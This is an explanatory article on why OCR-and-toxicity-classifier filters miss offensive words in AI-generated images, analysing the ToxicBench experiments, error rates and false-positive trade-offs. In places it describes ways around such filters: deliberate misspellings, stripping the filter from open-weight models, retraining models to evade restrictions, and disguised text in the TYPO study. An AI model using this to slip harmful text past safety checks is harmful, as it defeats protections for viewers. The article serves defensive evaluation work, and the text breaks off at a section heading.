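# Why OCR and text filters miss harmful words in AI-generated images

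## How an image generator's written words are checked

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. The better models can now put legible writing into their pictures, such as captions, shop signs and slogans on T-shirts. They can also write insults, slurs and sexual terms, and a company that offers such a model to the public has reason to catch those words before anyone sees them. The obvious safeguard, called the pipeline here, starts with optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds writing in an image and returns it as text. A model called a toxicity classifier then scores how likely the text is to be offensive. If the score is too high, the service withholds the picture or blurs the word.

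Suppose someone asks for a picture of a man holding up a board with the word "idiot" on it. The model draws the man, the board and the word, but the stem of the last letter bends and its crossbar runs into the edge of the board. A passer-by would still read the insult at once. The OCR software returns four correct letters and a wrong one, the classifier gives this unfamiliar string a low score, and the service shows the picture. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, by Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, includes real cases of this kind from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). The extracted text scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although human observers could still recognise the words as offensive.

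### How a model comes to write words

Many text-to-image models, including SD3, are diffusion models. They start with a grid of random noise. A neural network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the grid, the program subtracts that estimate, and the cycle repeats, often tens of times, until a picture remains. A separate language model, the text encoder, converts the prompt into lists of numbers for the network. The image model forms the strokes of a "t" the same way it forms the twigs of a tree, without using a font, so a stroke can go missing or run into its neighbour.

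Early image generators mostly wrote gibberish. Stable Diffusion's developers listed "cannot render legible text" among its known limitations. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) traced a good part of the trouble to the text encoder. Most encoders cut a prompt into pieces and replace each piece with an identification number. A common word usually becomes a single piece, so the input no longer contains its spelling. In T5, a widely used encoder, this happens to 87% of the most frequent English words. The researchers could recover the correct spelling of 66% of the most frequent words from the largest T5 encoder, and 98% from ByT5, a relative of T5 that takes in text byte by byte. They then trained image generators with both kinds of encoder, and those that received the letters spelled rare words more accurately than competing models by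 over 30 percentage points.

Later models render text far better. Kumar and colleagues credit the combination of several text encoders, as in the generators SD3 and FLUX. T5 is often one of those encoders, so access to individual letters can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) lists "reliably incorporating text into images" among the abilities of its new generator.

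Errors have become rarer but still occur. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 got 90% of the words right on CVTG-2K, and the 8-billion-parameter HiDream model 91%. The test has 2,000 prompts, each asking for two to five separate pieces of text in one picture. The error rate is probably lower for a single word on a single board, which is an easier task. Still, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, calls text rendering the weakest dimension for nearly all the models it covers.

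### From picture to verdict

Developers built earlier filters for generated images to detect nudity and violence. Aditya Kumar of the CISPA research centre explains in *Memes Without Hate Speech* (Koltermann, 2026) that these filters work on visual features and don't process the meaning of written words. Developers therefore use OCR to extract the words as text, which existing toxicity classifiers can check.

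The OCR software first searches the finished image for areas that look like writing and draws a box around each. Anything it fails to box is never read. A second component converts the contents of each box into characters and gives the result a confidence score. The operator can have the software discard boxes with low scores, because brickwork, bark and folds of cloth can all resemble letters, and keeping every guess would fill the output with false readings. But a malformed letter can also lower the score, so this step may discard a word that people can read.

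The operator then has to join the remaining pieces of text into one string, which involves choices that are easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues used Google's Cloud Vision service to grade the spelling on generated signs. They kept only the topmost box when the service returned several, deleted line breaks within a box, and ignored capitalization. These choices suit grading one prominent word. But a filter that kept only the topmost box would let through anything written lower down, and one that left line breaks in could split an insult that runs over two lines.

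Next comes the score. The pipeline that Kumar and colleagues built uses two freely available tools, EasyOCR for the reading and Detoxify for the classifying. The operator sets a threshold, the score above which the pipeline treats a text as offensive. If *x* is the image, *r*(*x*) the string that OCR returns, *s* the classifier's score and *τ* the threshold, the pipeline flags the image when

*s*(*r*(*x*)) > *τ*.

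The classifier receives only the string, not the image *x*, so it has no information about the bent letter, the board or the man holding it. A lower threshold catches more offensive text but also stops more harmless text. The service can block a flagged image, or blur or overwrite the word. Blurring depends on the boxes from the first step, so it can cover only the writing that OCR located.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) describe starting from 2,954 slurs and keeping the 437 that Detoxify scored above 0.9, so the classifier recognises every word on the list when it is typed. When the same words were drawn in images, the pipeline caught between about half and nine tenths of them, depending on the generator. Most of that loss must therefore arise between the prompt and the text that OCR extracts from the image.

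### Measuring errors and misses

Researchers measure how much a rendered word differs from the requested one using edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For example, turning "idiot" into "riot" takes two edits, deleting the first "i" and replacing the "d" with an "r".

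Kumar and colleagues compute this distance between the word requested in the prompt and the OCR output, but they had to adapt it because image generators often add extra words. If the requested word is "idiot" and the image contains "the village idiot speaks", the plain distance is 19, even though "idiot" is spelled correctly. Their variant compares the requested word with short runs of words from the OCR output and keeps the smallest distance, which here is 0.

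Edit distance has two weaknesses as a guide to harm. It mixes the generator's mistakes with those of the OCR software, because a perfect rendering that OCR misreads also gets a distance above zero. It also doesn't measure meaning. The harmless word "idiom" is one edit away from "idiot", but so is the string OCR produces when it misreads one bent letter in "idiot" on a board, where people would still read the insult.

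Two further measures describe the filter as a whole. The detection rate is the share of images the filter flags out of those made to contain offensive words. A false positive is a harmless image or text that the filter flags. Neither figure means much without the other, since a filter that blocked every image would have a detection rate of 100%. The detection rate counts images by what was requested, so it may include a few whose words are too mangled for a person to read, and missing those does no harm.

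False positives are hard to measure at the scale where they matter. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several safety detectors on 200 harmless images, and some flagged none. By the usual rule of thumb, a detector with that result could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5% of harmless images. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A filter that wrongly blocked 1.5% of that many harmless images would block 60 million a week.

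### Accidents, disguises and longer texts

The bent "t" on the board is a rendering error, which is a wrong, missing, fused or malformed letter that the generator produces by accident. A deliberate misspelling is one that a person makes on purpose while keeping the word recognisable. Both can get a readable insult past the pipeline, but they tend to cause failures at different stages. A malformed letter may match no character in any alphabet, which can lead the OCR software to misread it. A deliberate misspelling consists of well-formed characters, so OCR can transcribe it correctly, but the classifier may not recognise a spelling that was missing from its training data. Rendering errors also occur without any intent to evade a filter, so someone who types "idiot" correctly can still receive a picture whose insult the pipeline misses.

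Both problems concern single words, but the harm in an image's text can also lie in a whole passage. Zhu and colleagues collected 669 requests for material such as fabricated records, fake interfaces and dangerous instructions. One of their examples is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children unsafe advice about medication. Its harm lies in the advice, so a classifier trained to spot insults has little to detect even if OCR reads every letter correctly. The 11 image generators in the study refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test of longer written answers, in which the company had its models write their reasoning and a final answer to biology and cybersecurity questions inside an image, and then graded the answer. Checking material like this requires judging the purpose of a whole passage. A misspelled insult is a narrower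 problem, but in one respect it is harder for the pipeline, because detecting it depends on a few letters.

### Why checking the prompt does not settle the matter

Services also check the prompt, which is simpler than checking the image because the prompt is already text and needs no OCR. OpenAI runs a policy check on each request before generation begins and refuses those that fail. It also checks the finished image before showing it to the user, with a model that accepts both images and text.

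One reason for the second check is that an image can contain words that weren't in the prompt. Image models often add unrequested details that seem to fit the scene. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a requested bowl of apples that also contains oranges. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 also made up text when asked for a newspaper or blackboard with no wording specified.

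In *StepX-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often image generators add text when the prompt doesn't call for it. They generated three images for each of 1,633 such prompts, or 4,899 per model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium put text into 166 of them, about 3.4%, and FLUX.1-dev into 177. By the study's matching rule, only 21 of the 166 images and 8 of the 177 repeated words from the prompt, though the rule ignores very short fragments and may undercount slightly. Further training can make unrequested text more common. A version of the Stable Diffusion model that other researchers had trained to follow instructions, render text and please viewers all at once put text into 699 of the 4,899 images. The study counted text of any kind and did not measure how much was offensive. Probably very little was, but a check on the prompt can't catch offensive words that the model adds on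 its own.

The prompt also doesn't determine how its words will look in the image, and some words are offensive only next to a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues add that a strict prompt filter hinders harmless users and slows the service.

Their most serious objection, that a check works only if someone runs it, applies equally to the OCR pipeline. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls every step from request to picture, so users can't switch the filter off. Other developers publish their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Because the filter is a separate program that runs after the model has finished, they can leave it out. Koltermann notes that startups and developers widely use open models such as Stable Diffusion, and a startup that builds a public app on one can still run the pipeline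 on images before customers see them. But some people also retrain open models to get around content restrictions, and the five tested in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) include versions that community members had altered this way. The pipeline's accuracy makes no difference when someone uses such a model in private, which is why Kumar and colleagues turned to changing the weights themselves.

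## How errors add up from image to verdict

Kumar and colleagues' pipeline missed about half of the offensive images from one generator. Small errors at successive steps multiply, so a pipeline can miss that many even if no single component is bad.

To flag an offensive image, the OCR software first has to locate the writing. After that, it may read the word exactly, in which case the classifier will probably recognise it. Or it may return a string with wrong letters, which the classifier may or may not flag. The probability of detection is therefore

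P(located) × [P(read exactly) × P(flagged if exact) + P(read with errors) × P(flagged if altered)].

"Read exactly" means here that the string matches the word in the prompt, so the generator's mistakes count as well as the OCR software's.

### A seven-letter insult

Suppose a generator draws the seven-letter word "idiotic" in many images. To use invented numbers, it draws 98% of letters well, and the OCR software reads 99% of those correctly. Each letter then has a chance of about 0.97 of reaching the classifier intact. If errors strike each letter independently, the chance that all seven arrive intact is 0.97⁷, or about 0.81, so nearly one in five copies of the word reaches the classifier with at least one error.

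Suppose also that the OCR software locates the writing in 98% of images, and that the classifier flags every exact reading but only 40% of altered ones. Detection is then

0.98 × (0.81 × 1.0 + 0.19 × 0.4) ≈ 0.87.

Out of every 100 images, 13 get through. In 2 of these, the software never located the writing. In the other 11, it misread a word and the classifier passed the misread version.

With an accuracy of 0.90 per letter, the chance of reading all seven letters correctly falls to 0.90⁷, or about 0.48, and the chance of detection falls to about 0.67. The table adds a case with better lettering and a column for a more tolerant classifier. All its numbers are illustrative.

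| Accuracy per letter | Exact readings | Detection if the classifier flags 40% of altered strings | Detection if it flags 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

A classifier that tolerates misspellings raises the detection rate by only about 3 percentage points when the letters are nearly perfect, but by 20 when one letter in ten is wrong. Many classifiers handle misspellings poorly, partly because they split an unfamiliar string into fragments that have little to do with the original word. Longer words are also more likely to contain an error. If each letter has a 97% chance of being correct, a five-letter word like "idiot" has no errors 86% of the time and a twelve-letter word only 69%.

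The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. A sign that curves away from the viewer, or tiny lettering on a distant shop, can make OCR software misread several letters at once, while it reads other images without error. In an extreme case with 0.90 accuracy per letter, the software reads nine images in ten perfectly and gets every letter wrong in the tenth. It then reads 90% of the words exactly, rather than the 48% expected if errors were independent. People may be unable to read the tenth image either, in which case missing it does little harm.

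Errors can depend on each other in other ways. Some OCR software uses neighbouring letters to guess an unclear one, and may correct spelling as it reads. Blur that makes letters hard to recognise can also stop the software from locating them. The formula also uses one probability for all altered strings, although a classifier is presumably more likely to recognise a word with one wrong letter than a word with four.

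Measurements by Kumar and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. The earlier version of their paper reports the average number of edits between the requested offensive word and the closest text in the OCR output. This average was 0.42 for FLUX and 2.14 for SDXL, an older Stable Diffusion model, and the pipeline caught 91% of the offensive images from FLUX and 50% of those from SDXL. The three other generators lie in between, and across all five, detection falls as the average number of edits rises. That fits the formula, but the later version of the paper changes the average for SD3 from 1.00 to 1.84, which breaks the order.

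The FLUX figures also suggest that assuming independent errors is too pessimistic, or that the classifier tolerates more misreadings than in the example. If 0.42 edits were spread independently over seven letters, accuracy would be 0.94 per letter and about 65% of words would be read exactly. The classifier would then have to flag about three quarters of the misread words to reach 91% detection, even if the OCR software located every word. If the errors cluster in a few bad images, more words are read correctly, and the classifier can reach 91% by flagging a smaller share of the misread ones. The averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

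### Why a longer word list is not enough

If altered spellings cause most of the misses, one tempting remedy is to put the altered spellings on a list. The number of strings one edit away from a word is easy to count. For a word of seven lower-case letters with no doubled letters, such as "idiotic", there are

- 7 deletions, one for each letter
- 175 substitutions, because each of the 7 letters can change into 25 others
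- 201 insertions.

Inserting one of 26 letters in one of 8 places gives 208 combinations. But adding a second "t" just before the existing "t" gives the same string as adding it just after. Each of the seven letters produces one such duplicate, which leaves 201 distinct insertions and brings the total across all types of edit to 383.

*On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi, 2022) gives the general formula for the number of distinct strings that insertions can produce, which goes back to Levenshtein. One insertion into any word of *n* letters from an alphabet of *q* letters can produce 1 + (*n* + 1)(*q* − 1) strings. The number that one deletion can produce depends on the word, because deleting either "l" from "balloon" leaves the same string.

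A computer can easily store the 383 strings for every insult that one edit requires, but allowing two edits makes the list much longer. Norvig (2007), in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, counts 90,902 strings within two edits of the nine-letter word "something", with a swap of two neighbouring letters also counting as one edit. At that rate, the 437 words on Kumar and colleagues' list would need about 40 million entries. A program can compute the edit distance between two strings without storing any list, so this number isn't a serious obstacle.

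Some of those strings are ordinary words. "Biotic", "abiotic", "meiotic" and "idiomatic" are all within two edits of "idiotic", so a filter that tolerated two edits would block many biology posters. The problem is worse for short words. "Diet", "idol" and "divot" are all within two edits of "idiot", and "idiom" is only one away. But a filter that tolerated only one edit would miss a harmful word with one bent letter and one missing letter.

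In *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* (2012), Sood, Antin and Churchill flagged words in comments from a social news site if they were within a small edit distance of a word on a list of profanities. In a pilot run, the program flagged ordinary English words and people's first names, so they had it skip any word in an English dictionary or a list of names. They then tested it on 6,354 comments labelled by paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The word list alone found 37% of the profane comments, and 56% of its flags were right. Adding edit distance, with the dictionary and name checks in place, raised the share of profane comments found to only 42%, while the share of correct flags barely changed, at 55%.

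However, the dictionary check accepts any misreading that happens to produce a real word. If the OCR software reads a bent "idiot" as "idiom", the error passes. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, cite estimates that between 25% and 40% of spelling errors are valid English words. Those estimates come from people's writing, and the errors in generated images may follow a different pattern, but a dictionary will miss some of them.

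A more careful method weighs how likely each candidate word is. Given an observed string *x*, a spelling corrector of the kind Jurafsky and Martin describe picks the word *w* with the highest value of

P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*).

P(*w*) is how common the word *w* is, and P(*x* | *w*) is how likely it is that someone who meant *w* would produce *x*. One example is the typing error "acress". On these two probabilities alone, "across" narrowly beats "actress", by 2.8 billionths to 2.7. But the error appeared in the phrase "versatile acress whose", and "actress" wins easily once the corrector takes the neighboring words into account.

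An insult on a board often has no surrounding words for a corrector to use as context. Without context, a corrector tends to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with common ones. In a filter, that could turn a harmless surname into an insult. Jurafsky and Martin note that modern systems make a change only when the evidence is strong enough, which prevents some of these mistakes but leaves more real errors uncorrected.

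### The cost of a lower threshold

The operator can also lower the threshold so that the filter flags text that only weakly resembles an insult. This catches more misread words, but because harmless images far outnumber offensive ones, even a small rise in the false positive rate can add far more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 contains offensive writing, and that the pipeline catches 91% of those images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The 91% is its result with FLUX, and the other two numbers are invented. Out of a million images, the pipeline would flag 910 of the 1,000 offensive ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. A person reviewing all 10,900 flagged images would find that only about 8% are offensive.

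In general, if *p* is the share of images that are offensive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the operator lowers the threshold, detection might rise from 91% to 97% and the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. The pipeline would then catch 60 more offensive images per million and block 9,990 more harmless ones, or about 167 for each additional catch. The share of flagged images that are actually offensive would fall below 5%. These figures are illustrative too, and the true ratio depends on the classifier and on what people ask for.

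The result depends heavily on *p*. If 1 image in 100 were offensive, about 48% of the flags would be right under the original settings. So the same filter could work tolerably on a site that attracts abuse but be a nuisance on one that mostly produces birthday cards. The share of images that contain writing also matters. The OCR software normally returns nothing for a picture without text, so the classifier has nothing to flag. If only a fifth of harmless images contain writing, an overall false positive rate of 1% means a rate of 5% among those that do. Nearly all of the false flags would fall on people who make images with text, such as posters and greeting cards.

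How much a false positive matters depends on how the system responds. Blurring one word on a poster is a smaller imposition than refusing to show the whole poster. But an operator who wants few complaints will choose a high threshold, which lets more misread insults through.

### What the string cannot contain

The OCR software computes the string from the image, so the string can't contain any evidence that wasn't already in the image. This limit, known in information theory as the data processing inequality, remains even with better lettering, longer lists or a different threshold.

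Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a version of it for classifiers that sort things into two classes. Let *y* be the correct verdict on an image *x*, either "offensive" or "harmless", and let *z* = *r*(*x*) be the string that OCR returns. Write *c*(*x*) for the verdict of the best possible classifier of images and *c′*(*z*) for that of the best possible classifier of strings. Then

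P(*c*(*x*) ≠ *y*) ≤ P(*c′*(*z*) ≠ *y*).

The best classifier of the image makes no more errors than the best classifier of the string that OCR extracts from it. Anyone who has the image can run OCR on it and then apply any rule for strings, so every verdict that is possible from the string is also possible from the image, but not the reverse. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states the same result for any feature that a program computes from an image.

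OCR can add errors by returning the same string for different words. Suppose it returns "idiom" for 1,000 images, of which 980 show "idiom" and 20 show "idiot" with a bent last letter. A text classifier has to treat all 1,000 alike because it receives the same input each time. The best it can do is allow them all and make 20 errors. An image classifier can examine the last letter and catch at least some of those 20 without blocking any image that shows "idiom".

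Along with the shape of the letters, the string leaves out whether the word fills the picture or sits in small print on a distant wall. It also leaves out any marks over the word, such as a thick red line through "idiot" on a poster against bullying. An operator could keep some of this information by passing along the position and size of each box and the software's confidence in each reading, all of which the basic pipeline omits.

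But the inequality compares the best possible classifiers, which no service has. When a classifier learns from a limited number of examples, processing the input first can help. Turgeman and Tirer study this with two classes of artificial data, each a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. Their classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. It would become the best possible classifier with endless examples, but they show that with any finite number, divided equally between the classes, it does better after a suitable reduction in the number of dimensions.

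For example, with 500 examples of each class in 10,000 dimensions and centres four standard deviations apart, the classifier errs on about 14% of new points by their formula. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions cuts this to about 2.4%, close to the theoretical minimum of 2.3%. The reduction removes variation unrelated to the classes, which makes the centres easier to estimate, even though it adds no information.

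OCR can help in much the same way. It reduces a million pixels to a few characters, discarding details such as the colour of the board and the weather behind it, which usually don't affect whether a word is an insult. The classifier can then learn from ordinary typed comments, without labelled pictures. So the inequality doesn't show that an image classifier on the market today will beat the pipeline. Whether it does depends on how well its developers trained it, and the only way to find out is to test it.

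But the reduction in Turgeman and Tirer's proof preserves the full distance between the two centres, and OCR is not guaranteed to do the same. It keeps nearly everything that matters when a sign is clean and correctly spelled, but if a letter is bent, it may discard the stroke that separates "idiot" from "idiom".

### Words that are offensive only in some pictures

The scene can change what a word means even when every letter is correct. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "penetrating". In a picture about cybersecurity, the word refers to breaking into a computer system, but in a different scene it can suggest a sexual act. The earlier version of the paper uses "yellow fever". On a hospital wall, the phrase means a viral disease, but next to people from certain demographic groups it can suggest a sexual preference for them.

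In these cases, the pipeline can't give the right verdict on both pictures even when the OCR software finds the writing and reads it exactly. Both pictures contain the same string, so they get the same score, and a threshold low enough to stop the offensive picture would also stop the hospital poster. In the detection formula, the failure is in P(flagged if exact), which the worked example set at 1.0. For words like these it may be close to zero, since Kumar and colleagues report that none of the ready-made toxicity detectors they explored flagged a variety of such terms.

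The problem affects whole messages as well as single words. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) found in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* that image generators also produce pictures whose scene and writing are each harmless alone but harmful together.

Kumar and colleagues' detection rates don't cover this kind of failure, because their word list leaves out any word that the classifier labels harmless as plain text, even if the word would be offensive in certain scenes. Including such words would probably lower the detection rates.

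## Experiments on the whole pipeline with generated images

Most of the error rates in the worked examples above were invented. Kumar and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on generated images and counted how many offensive words it caught. They also tested two filters that look only at the picture, and both did worse than the pipeline. They posted their results in February 2025, and AAAI, a large annual conference on AI, published a revised version in March 2026.

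### Building the test

The team's test set, ToxicBench, combines 218 prompt templates with 437 offensive words. The templates come from CreativeBench, an existing set of prompts for testing how well image generators render text, and each has a gap for a word. With "idiot" in the gap, one template becomes a prompt for a little panda holding a sign that says "idiot". Others describe a storefront, a T-shirt, a book, a package or a digital screen, so the lettering varies in size, surface and style.

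The 437 words are those that Detoxify scored above 0.9 as typed text. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied a harmless partner for each, so every offensive prompt has a harmless version that differs only in that word. The team assigned 337 of the word pairs to training and 100 to testing, which, combined with the templates, gave 73,466 training pairs of prompts and 21,800 test pairs. Kumar and colleagues needed this split because they also retrained generators to stop writing such words, and they wanted to test the retrained models on words not used in training. The pipeline doesn't need a split because the team used EasyOCR and Detoxify without further training.

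For the detection experiment, the team gave offensive prompts to five generators and ran the pipeline on the images. Four are diffusion models: FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, and SD3, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, all from Stability AI. The fifth, Infinity, builds a picture by predicting a coarse version and then finer and finer ones.

The team also tried two filters for harmful scenes that use no OCR, the Stable Diffusion filter and the Multiheaded Detector.

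| Generator | OCR and Detoxify | Stable Diffusion filter | Multiheaded Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.83% | 46.45% | 16.24% |
| SD3 | 76.43% | 33.18% | 13.95% |
| Infinity | 64.78% | 31.23% | 9.67% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.64% | 34.32% | 6.40% |
| SDXL | 49.66% | 27.45% | 6.63% |

Infinity's figures appear only in the version that Kumar and colleagues posted online, since the conference paper concentrates on diffusion models.

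The team gives no number of images with the results, but it almost certainly counted 437 for each of the four diffusion models, one per word, rather than the 95,266 that all the combinations of words and templates would give. The pipeline's rates for SD3 and DeepFloyd IF, 76.43% and 60.64%, match 334 and 265 images out of 437. Of the twelve percentages for the four models, eleven match a whole number of images out of 437 when rounded or cut off at two decimals, and the twelfth is off by a hundredth of a point. A random percentage would match only about one time in fifteen. Infinity's figures don't fit 437, so its sample was probably a different size.

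With 437 images, chance could shift the SDXL rate by about 5 percentage points either way and the FLUX rate by about 3. The diffusion models' rates are at least 11 points apart, so their order is probably not due to chance. The 4-point gap between Infinity and DeepFloyd IF could easily be due to chance, if Infinity's sample was a similar size.

These rates apply to single images, but many services return several per request. If a request produces four images, each with the same independent chance of getting past the pipeline, at least one would get past it about 32% of the time with FLUX and 66% with SD3. The true figures are probably lower, because some words may be consistently hard for the pipeline to catch and others consistently easy. The experiment used only one image per word, so it can't show whether a miss was due to the word or to that particular image.

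### Why a picture filter catches some words

The Multiheaded Detector caught only 6% to 16% of the images, as expected of a filter for harmful scenes. The Stable Diffusion filter caught 27% to 46%, which needs more explanation.

Kumar and colleagues credit CLIP, an OpenAI model that the filter uses to convert an image into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the web so that an image and its caption get similar lists. Many of those images contain writing that also appears in the caption, such as a photograph of a shop with its name over the door. CLIP therefore learned to read to some extent, although OpenAI did not train it specifically to read. As a result, a picture of a written word can get numbers close to those for the word itself.

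The Stable Diffusion filter compares an image's numerical representation with those of a fixed list of concepts, most of them sexual, and flags the image if any concept is close enough. A sexual term on a T-shirt can trigger the filter even when nothing else in the picture is sexual. An insult like "idiot" has no obvious counterpart on such a list, so the filter probably misses most plain insults. This is untested, because the results don't separate insults from sexual terms or slurs.

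CLIP alone can't explain the gap. According to *GenBreak* (2025), the Multiheaded Detector also uses CLIP's image encoder, with separate outputs for sexual, violent and hateful content. Both filters therefore start from the same kind of information, and the gap may come from how they use it. The Stable Diffusion filter compares the picture with concepts that its developers expressed in words, so a word written in the picture can match one directly. The Multiheaded Detector was trained on labelled pictures of harmful scenes, and it may have learned to ignore the information about writing in CLIP's output.

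The Stable Diffusion filter may simply flag more images of every kind. Each offensive prompt has a harmless twin, so the team could have run the filters on harmless images too, but the published comparison gives no false positive rates. Without them, it isn't clear that a filter with a 46% detection rate is better than one with 16%. The pipeline's 91% is hard to judge for the same reason, since it may have come with many false alarms or very few.

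A service could also run the pipeline and the Stable Diffusion filter together. If their misses were unrelated, the share of images missed would fall from the pipeline's 9% to about 5% for FLUX, and from 50% to about 37% for SDXL. The real gain is probably smaller, because both filters work better when the lettering is clear and are likely to miss the same badly rendered images.

### Better lettering, fewer misses

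The pipeline caught the most images from FLUX. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to FLUX writing more clearly than the other generators, which lets OCR read its text more accurately. The online version of their paper also gives an F1 score for the text in each generator's images. Such scores generally combine how much of the requested text appears with how much of the text that appears was requested, and 100 is perfect. On offensive words, FLUX scored 97, SD3 93, DeepFloyd IF 84, Infinity 76 and SDXL 43. The pipeline's detection rates follow the same order, except that Infinity and DeepFloyd IF, which have similar detection rates, swap places. If the two orders were unrelated, they would agree this closely about one time in 24.

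Some of this agreement is to be expected, however, because the team used OCR for both measurements. If a generator often used an ornate font that people can read but EasyOCR can't, its text score and detection rate would both fall, even if it spelled every word correctly. The two picture filters provide a rough check because neither uses OCR. Both caught the most images from FLUX, and the Stable Diffusion filter caught the fewest from SDXL. This suggests that the writing in FLUX's pictures is clearer, although some other difference in style could have had the same effect.

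The scores show no consistent sign of another possible explanation, that generators have particular trouble with offensive words, perhaps because developers removed many of them from the training data. On harmless words, the five generators scored 99, 90, 84, 78 and 44, in the same order as above, each within 3 points of the generator's score on offensive words. SD3 did slightly better on the offensive ones.

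The average edit distances fit the pattern less well. In the conference paper, SD3 and DeepFloyd IF have almost the same average, at 1.84 and 1.85 edits, yet the pipeline caught far more of the images from SD3. A few images with badly garbled text can raise an average as much as many images with one wrong letter each, but they cause fewer misses. The revised figure for SD3 may also come from different images than the detection rates do, since the same paper still gives the old figure elsewhere and the detection rates stayed the same.

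The pipeline missed half of the images from SDXL, released in 2023, and 9% of those from FLUX, released a year later. If this pattern holds, accidental misses should become rarer as generators improve, but they may not disappear. Better generators can also produce convincing graffiti, neon signs and handwriting, which may be harder for OCR to read than plain capitals on a board. People who want posters and logos are likely to ask for these styles more often once generators can render them well.

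Deliberate misspellings shouldn't become rarer in the same way, because they depend on what people type. The classifier still has to recognise the altered spelling, however good the lettering and the OCR are. Better lettering could even make the problem slightly worse, since a weak generator sometimes mangles a disguised word until nobody can read it. The detection experiment provides no evidence on this point, because it started from a list of words that Detoxify already recognised, which excluded any disguise that fooled the classifier.

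### Words that the classifier already knew

Kumar and colleagues chose their offensive words by their Detoxify scores, so Detoxify flags 100% of them when it reads them in the prompt, which is the reported baseline. This choice separates words missed because they were damaged from words the classifier would never have recognised, but the detection rates then describe only the words that Detoxify recognises best. The 437 words are about 15% of the 2,954 candidates. Some of the other 2,517 may be too mild or ambiguous to block, but a service would probably want to stop others. Suppose a service has a list of 1,000 such words, and Detoxify recognises 600 of them when they are typed correctly. Even with perfect lettering and perfect OCR, the pipeline would catch only 60% of the images. If it caught 91% of the images with recognised words, as it did with FLUX, and none of the others, the overall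 rate would be about 55%.

The selection may overstate the pipeline's performance in a second way. If the threshold is, say, 0.5, a word that starts with a score of 0.95 can drop a lot because of a misshapen letter and still stay above it, while a word that starts at 0.55 falls below it after a small drop. The team left out words with middling scores, which are the ones a small error is most likely to push below the threshold. How much this matters depends on the threshold, which the paper doesn't give for this experiment.

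The results also treat all offensive words alike. Detoxify gives separate scores for insults, obscenity, threats, sexually explicit language and attacks on identity, and many words on the list fall under more than one of these. A service might accept missing a few mild insults but no racial slurs. With only a single percentage for each generator, it can't tell whether the misses are mostly the words it cares about least.

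### Images that nobody could read

The team did not report checking that each image contained a readable word. Some of the misses are probably pictures in which the generator left the board blank, wrote something else or produced illegible strokes. In the paper's user study, people judged only about 79% of the unaltered images from offensive prompts to be unsafe. The remaining 21% is large enough to matter, though it isn't a measure of unreadable images, because some people may have read a word and found it too mild to count.

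If half of each generator's misses were unreadable, excluding those images would raise the pipeline's detection rate from 91% to 95% for FLUX and from 50% to 66% for SDXL. FLUX, which spells better, would still have the higher rate, but the gap would shrink from 41 points to 29. The correction is largest for the generators with the worst lettering, which are also the most likely to produce unreadable text. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much harmful text gets past the pipeline with weak generators.

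Because of this flaw, the detection rates understate how often the pipeline catches readable insults, though the choice of words biases them in the opposite direction. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. In a cleaner test, several people would write down the word they see in each image without seeing the prompt. The detection rate would then cover only the images in which they could read an offensive word. The test would also identify images in which the generator had replaced the requested word with a different offensive one.

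### Newer generators

All five generators date from 2023 and 2024, and today's generators render text more accurately. If the pattern above holds, the pipeline should miss a smaller share of correctly spelled insults from a 2026 generator than the 9% it missed from FLUX. No repeat of the experiment with 2026 models, a different OCR program or another language has turned up. The closest study is *TYPO* (2026), which ran EasyOCR and a different classifier on images from GPT Image 2 and found that some kinds of disguised text made the check less effective. Because that study aimed to defeat filters, its results don't show how often the pipeline misses ordinary spellings.

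Every rate in the first column of the table depends on EasyOCR, so a different OCR program could change the numbers considerably. A program that is better at reading bent letters and text on busy backgrounds might catch many of the SDXL images that EasyOCR misread. Other languages add difficulties, such as accents that are easy to lose in small print and scripts in which neighbouring letters join.

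In April 2026, Koltermann reported that the team was working to apply its retraining method to newer diffusion models. Others could repeat the detection test in the meantime, since ToxicBench is freely available. Its evaluation code also lets users replace EasyOCR with another program.

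## Tests of OCR on distorted and generated text

OCR developers train their software mostly on text that was well formed, even if dirt, shadows or passing vehicles later hid part of it. Several studies from 2026 tested the software on generated images, where the letters themselves may be malformed.

### How OCR software reads a line

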